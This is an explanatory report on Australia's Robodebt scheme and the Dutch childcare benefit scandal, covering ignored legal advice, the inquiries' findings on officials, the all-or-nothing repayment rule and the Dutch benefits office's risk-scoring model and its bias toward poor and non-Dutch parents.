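A year later Human Services finally referred a tribunal ruling on averaging to Social Services. The tribunal member had relied on an article by Carney, and the ruling and article together persuaded Social Services to consult a private law firm, Clayton Utz. In August 2018 the firm delivered a draft opinion that the department could not use an average of tax office figures to determine someone's benefit. The draft was never finalised, and nobody acted on it. Greggery writes that departments made a practice of obtaining advice in draft and leaving it unfinished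 if it did not suit them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed that officials either have such drafts completed within three months or record why they did not.

The first court case began in early 2019, when Victoria Legal Aid filed a claim for Madeleine Masterton, who had been a student. Human Services then discovered that it had counted the same income twice, and cut her debt to about A$700 and later to nothing. Lawyers at the Australian Government Solicitor had told the department in March that averaging could not establish a debt for someone with uneven earnings. They said it could either defend the method in court or recalculate her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case. It chose to recalculate and, at the lawyers' suggestion, also took steps to consult the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on its most important legal questions.

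The government now disputed whether a court ruling would still serve any purpose, since Masterton owed nothing. Within weeks Deanna Amato brought a similar claim. According to Greggery, the facts of her case did not allow the department to recalculate her debt to zero, so it could not make the same argument against her. The tactic that had limited the effect of the tribunal rulings and delayed Masterton's case did not work against Amato.

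In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt unless the department also had evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. The government conceded Amato's case. On 19 November the Minister for Government Services announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averages alone. The settlement became formal shortly afterwards and included the court's declaration against averaging.

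### The time to stop

The length of the delay depends on which warning one counts from. The table shows the time from each warning to 19 November 2019, rounded to the nearest month where the date allows.

| Starting point | Date | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice at Social Services | Late 2014 | About 5 years |
| Approval by the cabinet committee | 25 March 2015 | 4 years 8 months |
| Full launch of the online system | September 2016 | 3 years 2 months |
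| Letter from the Australian Council of Social Service | December 2016 | 2 years 11 months |
| Carney's first ruling | 8 March 2017 | 2 years 8 months |
| Draft opinion from Clayton Utz | August 2018 | 1 year 3 months |
| Advice in Masterton's case | March 2019 | 8 months |
| Solicitor-General's advice | September 2019 | About 2 months |

The government had a sound legal objection on file for five years, but for the first months there were no debts to stop. December 2016 is a fairer starting point for judging its response to actual errors, because by then the department had both a legal warning and a stream of wrong debts. The scheme still ran for almost three more years. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet puts its end later, in mid-2020, when the government committed to cancelling or refunding the debts.

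The government acted only about two months after the Solicitor-General gave his advice. It could have asked him the same question in 2015, or after any of the later warnings. Each time, officials instead had a less authoritative opinion, which they could revise, leave unfinished or treat as applying to only one person's debt.

### What the two commissions found about individuals

The royal commission of 2023 heard 115 witnesses in public. Catherine Holmes, the commissioner, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She relied heavily on emails and briefings because direct evidence was scarce. In a sealed chapter she referred individuals to other bodies, including six to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. That chapter is now public, as Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports, and the investigations she recommended are complete.

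In April 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided to take no action on the six referrals. After complaints, its independent inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people referred, which under the law amounted to "officer misconduct". Geoffrey Nettle, a former judge, reconsidered the matter and recommended a full investigation. It began in April 2025 as Operation Myrtleford, under a deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour.

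Her report of March 2026 contains two findings of serious corrupt conduct. One concerns Withnell's false assurances to Social Services in 2015. The other concerns Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, who in 2017 intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. Wilson had at first believed Human Services' assurance that the scheme would not use averaging. When she learned that it did, she supported the claim that the scheme was lawful and did not tell the Ombudsman what had happened.

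Kilgour referred neither of them for prosecution. A criminal court could not use the key admissions, and she judged the remaining evidence insufficient for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Her own findings required proof only on the balance of probabilities.

Kilgour cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Morrison, Campbell, Musolino and Catherine Halbert, another senior official at Social Services. Holmes had made serious findings against all of them. She had found, for example, that Halbert knowingly gave the Ombudsman false explanations, and that in 2018 Musolino dishonestly overstated to Renee Leon, Campbell's successor, the legal case for averaging. Kilgour agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms but held that even serious maladministration is often not corruption under the Act that governs her commission.

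She also quoted the judge in the class action, who wrote in 2021 that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence they actually knew it was unlawful. He thought a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He wrote this before the royal commission obtained the internal documents, so his remark is not evidence of what they showed. His explanation fits the conduct of the officials who sincerely thought the new averaging was no different from the old, but not that of Withnell or Wilson.

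### The disagreement about Morrison

Holmes concluded that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled". The briefing he signed in February 2015 said the plan required new legislation, but the proposal he took to the cabinet committee a few weeks later said it did not. Ministers are responsible under the Cabinet handbook for the accuracy of what they submit, and Holmes reasoned that Morrison had failed in this duty by not asking why Social Services had changed its position.

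Kilgour thought the change would not have seemed odd to a minister. Departments often began with different views and resolved them while developing a proposal. Ministers treated the final version, with the secretaries' approval, as a guarantee that the departments had done so. Morrison was not a lawyer, and his portfolio had 51 proposals in that budget. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and worked mostly from summaries by the Department of Finance. Much of this account of the committee comes from Morrison's testimony, which Kilgour accepted and described as uncontradicted.

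The two also differ about what he would have been told if he had asked. Holmes believed Wilson would have said that Human Services had given up averaging. Kilgour thought the answer would probably have been that Social Services now better understood how the plan complied with the law. Either answer would have been wrong and would have reassured him, so they disagree mainly about what a minister owes the Cabinet. Holmes's standard would at least have put the question on record, while Kilgour's relies for protection on the officials who had already failed to object.

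Another dispute concerns Morrison's evidence that he had learned of an established practice of averaging when recipients did not respond. Holmes found this evidence untrue. Kilgour found that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, after a thorough search for other information, but she considered it unnecessary to decide whether anyone had told Morrison this before the committee met.

Morrison (2026) welcomed the outcome in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*. He wrote that it showed his evidence had not been untrue, which goes a little further than Kilgour did. He also blamed Social Services for withholding its advice that the scheme needed legislation. The final proposal did leave out that advice, but the briefing he had signed a month earlier included it. Morrison added that the original plan provided for a pilot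 as a safeguard and that he had left the portfolio before implementation. The pilots did take place, but the department launched the scheme nationally without properly evaluating them.

The public cannot easily judge which commission was right, because Kilgour held her hearings in private. The law allows public hearings only when circumstances are exceptional and it is in the public interest, and she decided that a referral from a royal commission was not exceptional. She also feared that public hearings might prejudice later trials, harm reputations and spread misunderstandings that were already common in commentary on the case. The concern about trials was reasonable, since she could not know whether any would follow, but none did. Australians could not watch the testimony that led Kilgour to a different view of Morrison, though they had been able to watch the witnesses before Holmes. After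 the commission's first decision to do nothing, the private hearings considerably harmed public confidence.

### Responsibility without a single decision-maker

Kilgour found "profound ignorance" of social security law in the Human Services compliance branch that designed the scheme. The branch's staff did not properly involve the department's lawyers. At Social Services, the secretary, Finn Pratt, left the proposal largely to Wilson. She failed to check with her staff that it was lawful and, after it was approved, failed to monitor whether Human Services kept its promise not to use averaging. Each department could assume the other had dealt with the problem.

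The lawyers gave opinions, but officials in the two departments decided whether to finish them, pass them on or follow them. Ministers relied on the secretaries' approval and later on the Ombudsman. The automated system removed the compliance officer, who might also have objected, so no official had to personally approve a particular false claim.

This division made it easy to avoid the question, but either secretary could have asked the Solicitor-General for advice, and a minister could have insisted on it. Kilgour proposed that a competent independent lawyer certify any such measure in writing before it goes to Cabinet. She considered the royal commission's similar recommendations on budget proposals sufficient, and the Prime Minister's department told her in February 2026 that they were in force. Those rules apply before a scheme begins, so they would not have required anyone to suspend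 Robodebt in 2017, when Taylor wrote to her secretary and Carney ruled that the debts had no legal basis.

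## How Dutch parents came to owe whole years of childcare benefit

Australian officials carried on despite a tribunal's repeated rulings against the debts, whereas the highest Dutch administrative court, the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing rule from at least 2011 until October 2019. The fullest account of how this happened is *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the 2020 report of the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, a parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020.

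### What a missing €200 could cost

In a hypothetical case, a year of childcare costs €15,000. The benefit covers €13,000, and the parent has to pay the remaining €2,000. She pays €1,800. When the benefits office settles the year, it finds that she paid €200 too little.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had no right to any benefit that year, so she owes the office €13,000. She no longer has the money because it went to the childminder. Lawyers and politicians proposed several milder ways to treat the same shortfall, with widely different results.

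| Treatment of the shortfall | Calculation | She repays |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | No right to benefit for the year | €13,000 |
| Reduce the benefit by the unpaid percentage of her share | €200 is 10 per cent of €2,000; 10 per cent of €13,000 | €1,300 |
| Collect only the unpaid part of her share | €2,000 minus €1,800 | €200 |
| Set the benefit in proportion to the costs paid | She paid €14,800 of €15,000, so she keeps 98.67 per cent of €13,000 | €173 |

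The government adopted the last method in December 2019. Under the old rule she would have repaid 75 times as much.

The office first applied the rule to parents who had not paid their full share, and later to those with faults in their paperwork, such as a missing signature. Because the benefit rises as income falls, the largest demands generally went to the parents who earned least. When a committee member told a former senior official at the social affairs ministry that some parents had repaid 25 times their own share, he agreed that this had been the policy.

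### How a strict reading became the only one

The 2005 act on income-related benefits was severe from the start. The Council of State, which also advises on bills, had recommended a hardship clause to let the office depart from the rules in unforeseen or distressing cases. The government declined, arguing that an office with so many payments to make had to work like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt it. Members of parliament drafted an amendment to add such a clause but never brought it to a vote.

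Even so, neither the act nor the debates on it prescribed the all-or-nothing rule. Article 26 required people to repay all of any benefit they had wrongly received, but left open how much of a payment was wrong when a parent was €200 short. Parliament never made the article's meaning clear, as van Nispen (2024), chair of a second inquiry, said when presenting its findings.

In 2009 the benefits office suspected fraud at several large childminding agencies, including De Appelbloesem, where parents paid little or no share of the cost. It asked the state's lawyer whether it could set these parents' benefit at zero. He advised lowering the benefit after assessing each case, and saw room for a proportional award. He thought setting it at zero was also arguable, as long as parents had the chance to show what they had paid. The office took a harder line than either of these without consulting ministers,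 and looked to the courts to confirm it.

Judges upheld the benefits office's demands that parents repay whole years of childcare benefit. The office took these rulings as proof that it was right, and each new ruling made it harder for the office to change its approach.

The experts who advised the committee disagree about whether the office could have abandoned its strict reading of the law. Marseille, a law professor, was convinced that the judges would have accepted a proportional method if the office had started with one. Zijlstra, another professor, analysed the case law and was more doubtful. The judges regarded the strict reading as compulsory, so after their first rulings the office had almost no legal room to depart from it, and he thought it unlikely that they would have changed their minds sooner if asked. Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, held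 that the office should have reconsidered before the court did, because it was better placed to see the consequences.

Zijlstra's caution is reasonable for the years after 2011, but it does not excuse the office's choice in 2009, when it had written advice supporting a milder course and no court had ruled against that course. The judges also share the blame, because they held that they did not have to check whether the repayment demands were proportionate.

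The judges' reading of the law could also produce odd results. In December 2012 they upheld a demand that a parent repay a whole year's benefit because she had not shown that she had paid all her childcare costs. In the same ruling they noted that a parent whose childminder gave the money back under a written gift agreement would have kept her right to benefit. A parent with such an agreement could therefore keep the full benefit while bearing none of the cost, yet this parent lost a year's benefit over a small gap in what she could show she had paid.

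### The Bulgarian fraud and the demand for speed

In the spring of 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefit. The case became known as the Bulgarian fraud. It did not involve childcare benefit, but the same office paid all three benefits. Two coalition agreements had already promised a harder line on fraud. Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, visited the office in June and told the staff that his patience had run out. He warned parliament that stricter controls could also affect honest citizens, for instance by making them wait longer for their money.

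Senior officials expected action against fraud to harm innocent people in ways beyond longer waits. On 28 May 2013 Peter Veld, the director-general of the tax authority, set up a management team on fraud. The minutes of its first meeting record that the good would suffer with the bad and that the authority should prevent this as far as possible, but not how it would do so.

The office also received €25 million a year for extra checks, most of it from the childcare budget, on condition that it saved the same amount each year by refusing incorrect claims. It hired about 100 people with the money. Officials called this plan the "fraud business case", although Gerard Blankestijn, who then ran the office, testified that the savings came from ordinary errors in applications. The savings target stayed in place until 2019. To meet it, in late 2018 the office moved staff who handled parents' objections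 to its decisions onto extra checks, and then postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks.

Mark Rutte, the prime minister, chaired a committee of ministers on fraud from June 2013. That autumn its members toned down a letter to parliament, adding that honest errors differed from fraud and that the government should respond proportionately. By then the office's new approach was well under way, and the letter hardly affected it. Rutte later conceded that the emphasis on toughness might have made staff feel they could cross a line.

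Weekers resigned in January 2014 over late payments. A new rule requiring each applicant to use a single bank account number had delayed money for many people. His successor, Eric Wiebes, took over an office under political pressure to pay on time and to stop fraud.

### CAF 11, from suspicion to a ruling

In August 2013 the tax authority created the fraud team CAF (*Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators*) to find "facilitators", people who organised fraud for others. The team investigated an agency or childcare centre and advised the benefits office, which could then stop payments to all of that business's customers at once and demand documents from them. The team could not stop payments itself. According to the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, these investigations almost never led to the prosecution of the childcare business, but parents often lost their benefit as a result.

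The officials in charge knew that this would hit innocent people. At the team's first evaluation, in February 2014, its senior manager described a typical group of customers as 80 per cent wrong and 20 per cent right. He had no data for these percentages and testified that he had meant them as a warning. Veld accepted the approach. The managers decided to tell their political superiors about the 20 per cent, and the item stayed on their action list for a long time before it disappeared. Wiebes could not remember hearing about it. In February 2014 the managers also lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

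CAF 11 was the fraud team's file on Dadim, a childminding agency. It began with two 2011 reports by the municipal health service, which inspects childcare. In late 2013 members of the team visited 16 childminders. On 10 April 2014 an employee in the benefits office's enforcement section, who also worked for the team, ordered the office to stop the benefits of about 302 parents. The order form gave no adequate reason.

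The team inspected the agency's own records only at the end of May. It then consulted the tax authority's criminal investigators and the public prosecutor, and together they concluded there was no fraud at Dadim, but the stop still went ahead. Even if the managers' guess of 20 per cent had been right, the stop would have hit about 60 innocent parents.

*Geen powerplay maar fair play* (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), the National Ombudsman's report, examined how 232 of the families were treated. After stopping their benefit, the benefits office asked the parents for evidence, confirmed its decision to stop the benefit in nearly every case and reclaimed the benefit for 2012, 2013 and 2014. It did not say which documents were missing or unsatisfactory, so parents who objected hardly knew what to argue. From September 2014 they could not apply again.

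Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who pursued the case for years, described the result in a debate published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. Parents sent in papers, were told these were not enough, and sent more without learning what the office wanted. Decisions on objections should have taken six weeks but took one and a half to two years.

Some of this secrecy was deliberate. The government confirmed in a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer that staff were told in an internal note of 9 December 2014 not to inform citizens that they had been under investigation. It called the note a helpful hint between colleagues and denied that it was an official instruction.

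On 8 March 2017, the day Terry Carney first ruled against Robodebt, the Council of State found that the office had stopped a CAF 11 family's benefit without due care and in breach of the rules on suspending payments. The judges still accepted the all-or-nothing rule.

The trade publication Nextens reports on another family, from whom the office reclaimed the benefit for 2014 because the parents had not paid all their childcare costs that year. The judges found that the parents had been unable to pay from September to December because the office had suddenly stopped their benefit.

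People, not software, made the decisions at every stage of CAF 11. An employee ordered the stop, colleagues examined the papers, and other colleagues left the objections unanswered. But they started from the belief that the parents were fraudsters.

### The label that ruled out an affordable plan

A parent who could not repay at once could normally ask for a personal payment plan. The tax authority set a monthly amount she could afford and stopped collecting whatever remained after two years. For three more years, it could still deduct the debt from her benefits and tax refunds. The plan limited the financial harm to parents on low incomes.

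The authority refused such a plan to anyone whose debt it attributed to intent or gross negligence. That person had to repay everything under the standard plan, in 24 equal monthly instalments. The parent in the example would owe about €542 a month for two years. If she fell behind, the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home, and in principle it never had to stop collecting. Debt counselling services could turn her away because of the "intent or gross negligence" label.

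Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019. In 2020 the government examined a sample and considered 94 per cent of the labels unjustified by the standards of that time. The authority could therefore seldom support this very serious accusation. Some of these parents may still have acted dishonestly, because the 94 per cent includes cases in which officials had recorded their reasons badly or had not explained them to the parent.

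Wiebes had told parliament in November 2014 that the refusal applied to *proven* intent or gross negligence. But according to notes from the tax authority to a later state secretary, about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan failed because of the label, often on the judgment of a single official. A common reason was that a parent had been late to report that childcare had ended. The authority also used a minimum amount of debt as a criterion, which mainly caught people with low incomes, since they received the most benefit.

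In an internal memo of February 2016, officials proposed going further and giving the label to every parent who owed more than €3,000, without any check, to clear 7,000 requests quickly. They would have treated the size of a parent's debt as evidence of bad intentions. When the committee reported, it was still unknown whether anyone had carried out the plan.

### Two ministries and a solution from 2014

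The finance ministry was responsible for the tax authority, while the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment was responsible for the law on childcare benefit. The tax authority had introduced the strict rule but later asked for a milder one, and the officials in charge of the law refused. In Australia, by contrast, the department responsible for the law had raised the objection.

In October 2012, Veld wrote to warn Weekers that parents at De Appelbloesem might have to repay as much as a typical annual salary. Weekers wanted to collect only their unpaid share and approved a plan to do so on 17 December. Two days later, the court ruled on the gift agreements. Weekers's officials then advised him that the law required full recovery, and in February 2013 he agreed to it. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of social affairs, read in a note that month that the consequences were "sour" for parents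 and the amounts often large. He asked no further questions, which he later regretted.

Asscher's officials told him in August that year that reclaiming the full benefit was a very heavy punishment for parents who had not known the rules. He responded by giving better information to parents and childcare businesses. Affected families also wrote to him about debts ranging from about €8,000 to more than €30,000. He replied sympathetically but said he could not intervene in individual cases.

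The best opportunity came at the end of 2014, after another fraud case, at the childcare organisation De Parel. Wiebes wrote in the margin of a briefing that an outsider might wonder why the tax authority reclaimed the whole amount. In December the authority proposed to the social affairs ministry basing the benefit on the costs parents had actually paid, except in cases of fraud. The government adopted essentially this method five years later.

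Officials at social affairs meant to include the proposal in Asscher's Christmas reading, but they left it out. On 30 January 2015 they told colleagues that the ministry did not plan to change the law. Wiebes had promised to phone Asscher if this happened, but nobody told Wiebes that it had, and he forgot. In July a document for Asscher stated that the matter was no longer a priority for Wiebes. Veld later testified that he could not imagine where that claim came from.

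In January 2016, Wiebes noted on a document that he still thought it reasonable to collect only the parents' share, even if the law did not allow it, and he asked for a meeting on De Parel. His officials described so much wrongdoing by parents that he came away reassured. According to slides that they probably showed him, 87 per cent of De Parel parents had no right to benefit. That figure is weak evidence of dishonesty, because under the all-or-nothing rule a parent with one small gap in her payments also had no right to benefit.

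Asscher's ministry was meanwhile designing a system in which the state would pay childcare providers directly. This would have prevented many large reclaims but would not have helped parents already in debt. By September 2016, about 20,000 parents had childcare benefit debts that they could not pay off in any normal way. The government abandoned the new system in April 2018.

Several ministers testified that important information from the tax authority never reached them, and two of them spoke of a "layer of clay" between themselves and the staff. The record largely supports them on the intent or gross negligence label, because their officials did not describe the practice to them in detail until late 2019. It supports them less on the all-or-nothing rule, because Weekers, Wiebes and Asscher had all read about its consequences by the end of 2014, and Weekers and Wiebes had thought it unreasonable.

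### The memo and the Ombudsman's report of 2017

In November 2016 the National Ombudsman announced an investigation into CAF 11. Managers at the benefits office asked Sandra Palmen, its new senior legal adviser, to study the file. She delivered her memo on 13 March 2017, five days after the Council of State's ruling. She called the office's conduct reprehensible, asked how it could have stopped the benefits of 300 citizens on the wrong legal basis, and advised the managers to uphold the parents' complaint and offer compensation.

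The next day, the managers discussed only the procedure for dealing with the memo. They chose to examine each family individually, against the advice in the memo. When the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, came to talk about a solution, the officials asked her for more documents. She broke off the talks after two meetings.

In the Ombudsman's report, published on 9 August, Van den Berg and colleagues concluded that the office had left the families in an impossible position for years. The Ombudsman recommended an apology and some form of compensation. The Ministerie van Financiën's note of 8 September, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017), dealt with the legal consequences of apologising. Wiebes wrote on it that he had no objection to an apology, but that the authority should not be too humble.

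A week later Wiebes answered questions from Omtzigt. In the reply, published by the Tweede Kamer, he defended the method of 2013 and 2014 as fitting the political and social context of those years. Asked whether parents had suffered unnecessarily great harm, he replied that there was no sign of it. He later told the committee that this answer was "idiotic". None of the briefings that he or his successor, Menno Snel, received on the Ombudsman's report mentioned Palmen's memo.

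Snel took office in October 2017 and decided that only parents who turned out to have been entitled to benefit would receive an apology. Those who wanted damages could apply individually. His officials correctly assured him that the office had stopped cutting off whole groups in 2016. He and the head of the tax authority therefore treated CAF 11 as an isolated, closed case. Neither asked how many other groups had been treated the same way before 2016, or whether those families were still paying.

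Questions from journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws led officials to re-examine the file in June 2019, and Snel learned how weak the grounds for suspicion had been. The memo also resurfaced then. A factsheet for Snel mentioned it, but the next version left it out. The director of the office saw no need to send him the memo because the ruling and the Ombudsman's report already existed. Parliament received the memo without its most important passages in October 2020, and got the full text only after a committee member had read from it at a public hearing.

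Snel now wanted to compensate the CAF 11 families, but the cabinet feared legal risks and an expensive precedent, so it first asked an outside committee for advice. That summer he also learned that the authority was still forcibly collecting debts from parents in other CAF cases. He let this continue until early November, when he paused it under pressure from parliament.

### The end of the rule

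On 9 October 2019 Snel and Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, decided to develop a method based on the costs parents had paid. On 23 October the Council of State abandoned its case law. In a debate published by the Tweede Kamer, a member of parliament explained that, after this change, someone who had made a €100 mistake no longer had to repay €10,000. The cabinet put the new method into force by decree on 25 December. Officials had believed for years that they needed a change in the law, but nobody had ever given ministers a draft.

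The strict rule ended ten years after the advice of the state's lawyer, seven years after Veld's note to Weekers, and two years and seven months after Palmen's memo. The practice of stopping benefits for whole groups ended earlier, in mid-2016, but this did not help families already affected, because the office kept pursuing their debts.

### Two inquiries and a resignation

The parliamentary committee of inquiry into childcare benefit (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag) reported on 17 December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the cabinet for a law that left no room for individual circumstances, the tax authority for the way it treated parents, and the administrative courts for neglecting their duty to protect parents. Together, it wrote, these failures left parents without a chance for years. It attributed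 the long delay largely to a culture in which each official or minister looked after one part of the problem and nobody took responsibility for the whole.

Parliament had asked the committee to examine ministers and senior officials. Its task did not cover junior staff, blacklists or the use of nationality in risk profiles. Its report is therefore strong evidence of why the debts were so large and lasted so long, but it cannot show how the office picked the families it checked.

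The whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. On the same day Rutte sent parliament the government's response, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (Rijksoverheid, 2021). In the debate that followed, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the speaker for Rutte's own party agreed that citizens had suffered a great injustice. The failure had stretched over several cabinets, and some of the ministers who had received the early warnings had left office before the resignation.

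A second inquiry, by the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, examined why it could happen and looked more widely at the state's fight against fraud. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), appeared on 26 February 2024. The committee's chair, Van Nispen, traced much of the misery to wrong political choices in the design of social security and benefits laws. He said the benefits act had left parents with the financial risk of a mass process that offered them little protection.

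In its reply, the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid (2024) recalled that an earlier cabinet had called the affair a "black page" in the history of Dutch government, and wrote that the present cabinet again agreed with that description. In October 2024, in *Vragen van het lid Stultiens*, Stultiens (2024) cited the inquiry's conclusion that another such scandal could happen tomorrow and asked the prime minister why it was taking so long to prevent one.

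## The Dutch risk model and its part in the harm

The parliamentary inquiry of 2020 explained why Dutch parents owed so much, but not how the benefits office chose which families to check. The CAF team chose some of them, usually because it suspected a childcare business. From April 2013 the office also used a risk classification model to choose others. The model is the part of the affair closest to modern AI, and the government has since published enough data for a rough estimate of how much of the harm came through it.

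### A score every month

The office used the model for childcare benefit and rent benefit, running it once a month before paying out. A letter to parliament of 26 November 2021, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), describes the routine. Each draft decision received a score between 0 and 1, where 1 meant the highest risk of an error. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, mentions checks of the top 100 each month. But staff made about 26,000 checks of childcare benefit from 2014 to 2019, or roughly 370 a month, so they must often have checked more than 100.

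The officials who checked the files did not know the risk score or why a file had been selected. They compared the file with the legal conditions and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong. The office recorded these checks under the heading "high risk", according to the Ministerie van Financiën's April 2022 study, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. Officials may therefore have known that a file was under suspicion without being able to judge whether the suspicion made sense.

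During a check, new applicants received no money, sometimes for months. Existing recipients kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested. Some parents wrongly lost benefits because they had not sent in their papers or the office had not recorded the papers properly. The model scored only the advances, so it played no direct part in the final settlement after the end of the year.

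The office last used the model to select applications in November 2019, when it needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints. Management formally ended its use in July 2020 because the office had not properly described the privacy risks, as European data protection law required. Between those dates, other teams continued to use scores from the last run.

### Examples and indicators

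Employees built the model in 2013 from applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. For each indicator, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre, the software looked for a cut-off that separated the two groups. Values common among the incorrect applications raised the risk score and values common among the correct ones lowered it, without anyone having to establish the reason for the link.

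Data analysts and enforcement staff proposed the model's several dozen indicators from experience and took some ideas from HR60, an earlier set of scoring rules. The office had introduced HR60 in late 2012 to clear a backlog of final settlements, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024). The new model's indicators included the type of childcare, the applicant's age and income, the number of children, existing benefit debts and whether the applicant had a partner. The tax authority acknowledged that, from at least March 2016, a low income had raised the score and a high one had lowered it, as reported in NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*.

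Another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The ministry gives two reasons for including it. The Bulgarian fraud was in the news while employees were developing the model, and staff had found that applicants without Dutch citizenship sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. Applicants with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013 and, after an explanation from the office, concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in their effects. The office nevertheless kept the indicator for childcare benefit until October 2018, when it no longer helped predict errors. For rent benefit it still helped a little, but the office removed it there too after April 2019.

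Officials' reading of the law determined what counted as an error. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a second letter dated 8 December, explains that officials could mark a whole application as unjustified if they found a small part of the parent's share unpaid. The office then used such judgments to train the model. A small parental contribution often added a lot to the score, and poorer parents have the smallest contributions because the benefit rises as income falls. The all-or-nothing rule therefore probably influenced whom the model selected, as well as how much they had to repay.

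### How origin and poverty raised the score

A model can give foreign-born parents higher risk scores even if it has no information about where they were born. One indicator in the Dutch model was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which immigrants receive only after they arrive. According to the office's privacy assessment, this indicator was used to find out how long someone had been in the country.

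Suppose newcomers make more mistakes because they do not yet know the system. Incorrect applications in the training data will then more often have a recent number, so the model will raise the score of anyone with such a number, including newcomers who filled in everything correctly. No single indicator was enough to trigger a check, but being single and poor can raise such a parent's score further, until she is among the people whom officials check.

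For the April 2022 study, the ministry traced about 92,000 checks, on 79,000 people, that had resulted from the model since 2014. It compared the people checked from 2015 onwards with everyone receiving the benefit halfway through each year. The table gives the study's averages for childcare benefit, except for the age of the citizen number, which is a median.

| | Selected for a check | All recipients |
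|---|---|---|
| Dutch citizenship | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Age of citizen number | 2 years | 28 years |
| Monthly work hours needed to justify the childcare | 147 | 57 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The figures in the first row imply that parents without Dutch citizenship were roughly six times as likely to face a check as parents with it. The study could not determine how much of this difference was due to the citizenship indicator, because the indicators affected one another and their weights kept changing.

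In November 2019, for an advisory committee, the office examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year. It had already removed the citizenship indicator, the most obviously discriminatory one, but 21 per cent of these applicants still lacked Dutch citizenship, compared with under 5 per cent of the others. The remaining indicators were evidently enough to produce a large difference.

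The ministry's partial explanation for why people with low incomes had the highest scores is that they receive the most benefit and so risk the largest reclaims. That would give the office a reason to check them, but it explains their scores less well, since the model predicted whether an application contained an error, not how much the error would cost.

All these figures concern citizenship. Parents with a Dutch passport and a migrant background counted as Dutch, so the study cannot show whether the model selected them more often than other Dutch parents.

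### Checks that seem to prove the model right

A model can also appear more accurate than it is because officials check only the applications it scores highest. Imagine 5,000 applications from recent immigrants and 5,000 from other parents. In each group, 10 per cent of the applications, or 500, contain an error. The office can check 200 applications a month. The first training examples happened to include many mistakes by immigrants, so the model gives immigrants the highest scores, and officials use all 200 checks on their applications. They find 20 errors among the immigrants and none among the other parents, whose applications they have not checked.

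If analysts treat every unchecked application as correct, immigrants will seem to be the only people who make mistakes, and the next version of the model will give them even higher scores. Training on checked applications alone does less damage, because the analysts can see that 180 of the 200 were correct, but they still cannot learn that the other group makes just as many mistakes.

Strict checks add to the problem. Suppose officials also record an error in a quarter of the 180 correct applications, because a receipt is missing or a parent has not answered a letter. They would then report 65 errors in 200 checks, or about a third, although the true rate is a tenth. If they had divided the checks at random and been equally strict with everyone, they would have found about the same rate in both groups.

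The Dutch office used the results of checks prompted by the model to train it further. About 60 to 70 per cent of these checks ended with a lower benefit or none, but officials were so strict that this is weak evidence that the model was good at finding real mistakes.

The effect seems to have had limits. Officials also checked some applications chosen at random, and the ministry says the citizenship indicator lost influence as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch citizenship. For childcare benefit, training seems to have corrected a prejudice about citizenship that employees had built into the model, though this took five years. In 2022 the ministry recommended random samples and control groups for future models.

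### The separate fraud blacklist

The tax authority also kept a register of suspected fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which people sometimes confuse with the model. In the benefits office, an employee read incoming reports of possible fraud and decided by hand which to enter. Colleagues put about half of the people registered there on a watch list as well. Officials then checked every application or change those people made, often for a long time. The ministry could not explain why some people were on the watch list and others were not. The tax authority shut down FSV in February 2020 because it violated data protection law in several ways.

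The model was not automatically linked to the FSV blacklist, and a high score did not normally put a parent on that list. The benefits office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, later examined 600 childcare checks that had followed from the model. It had entered 17 of those applicants in FSV within a year, compared with 24 of 600 applicants it had checked for another reason, according to its *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024).

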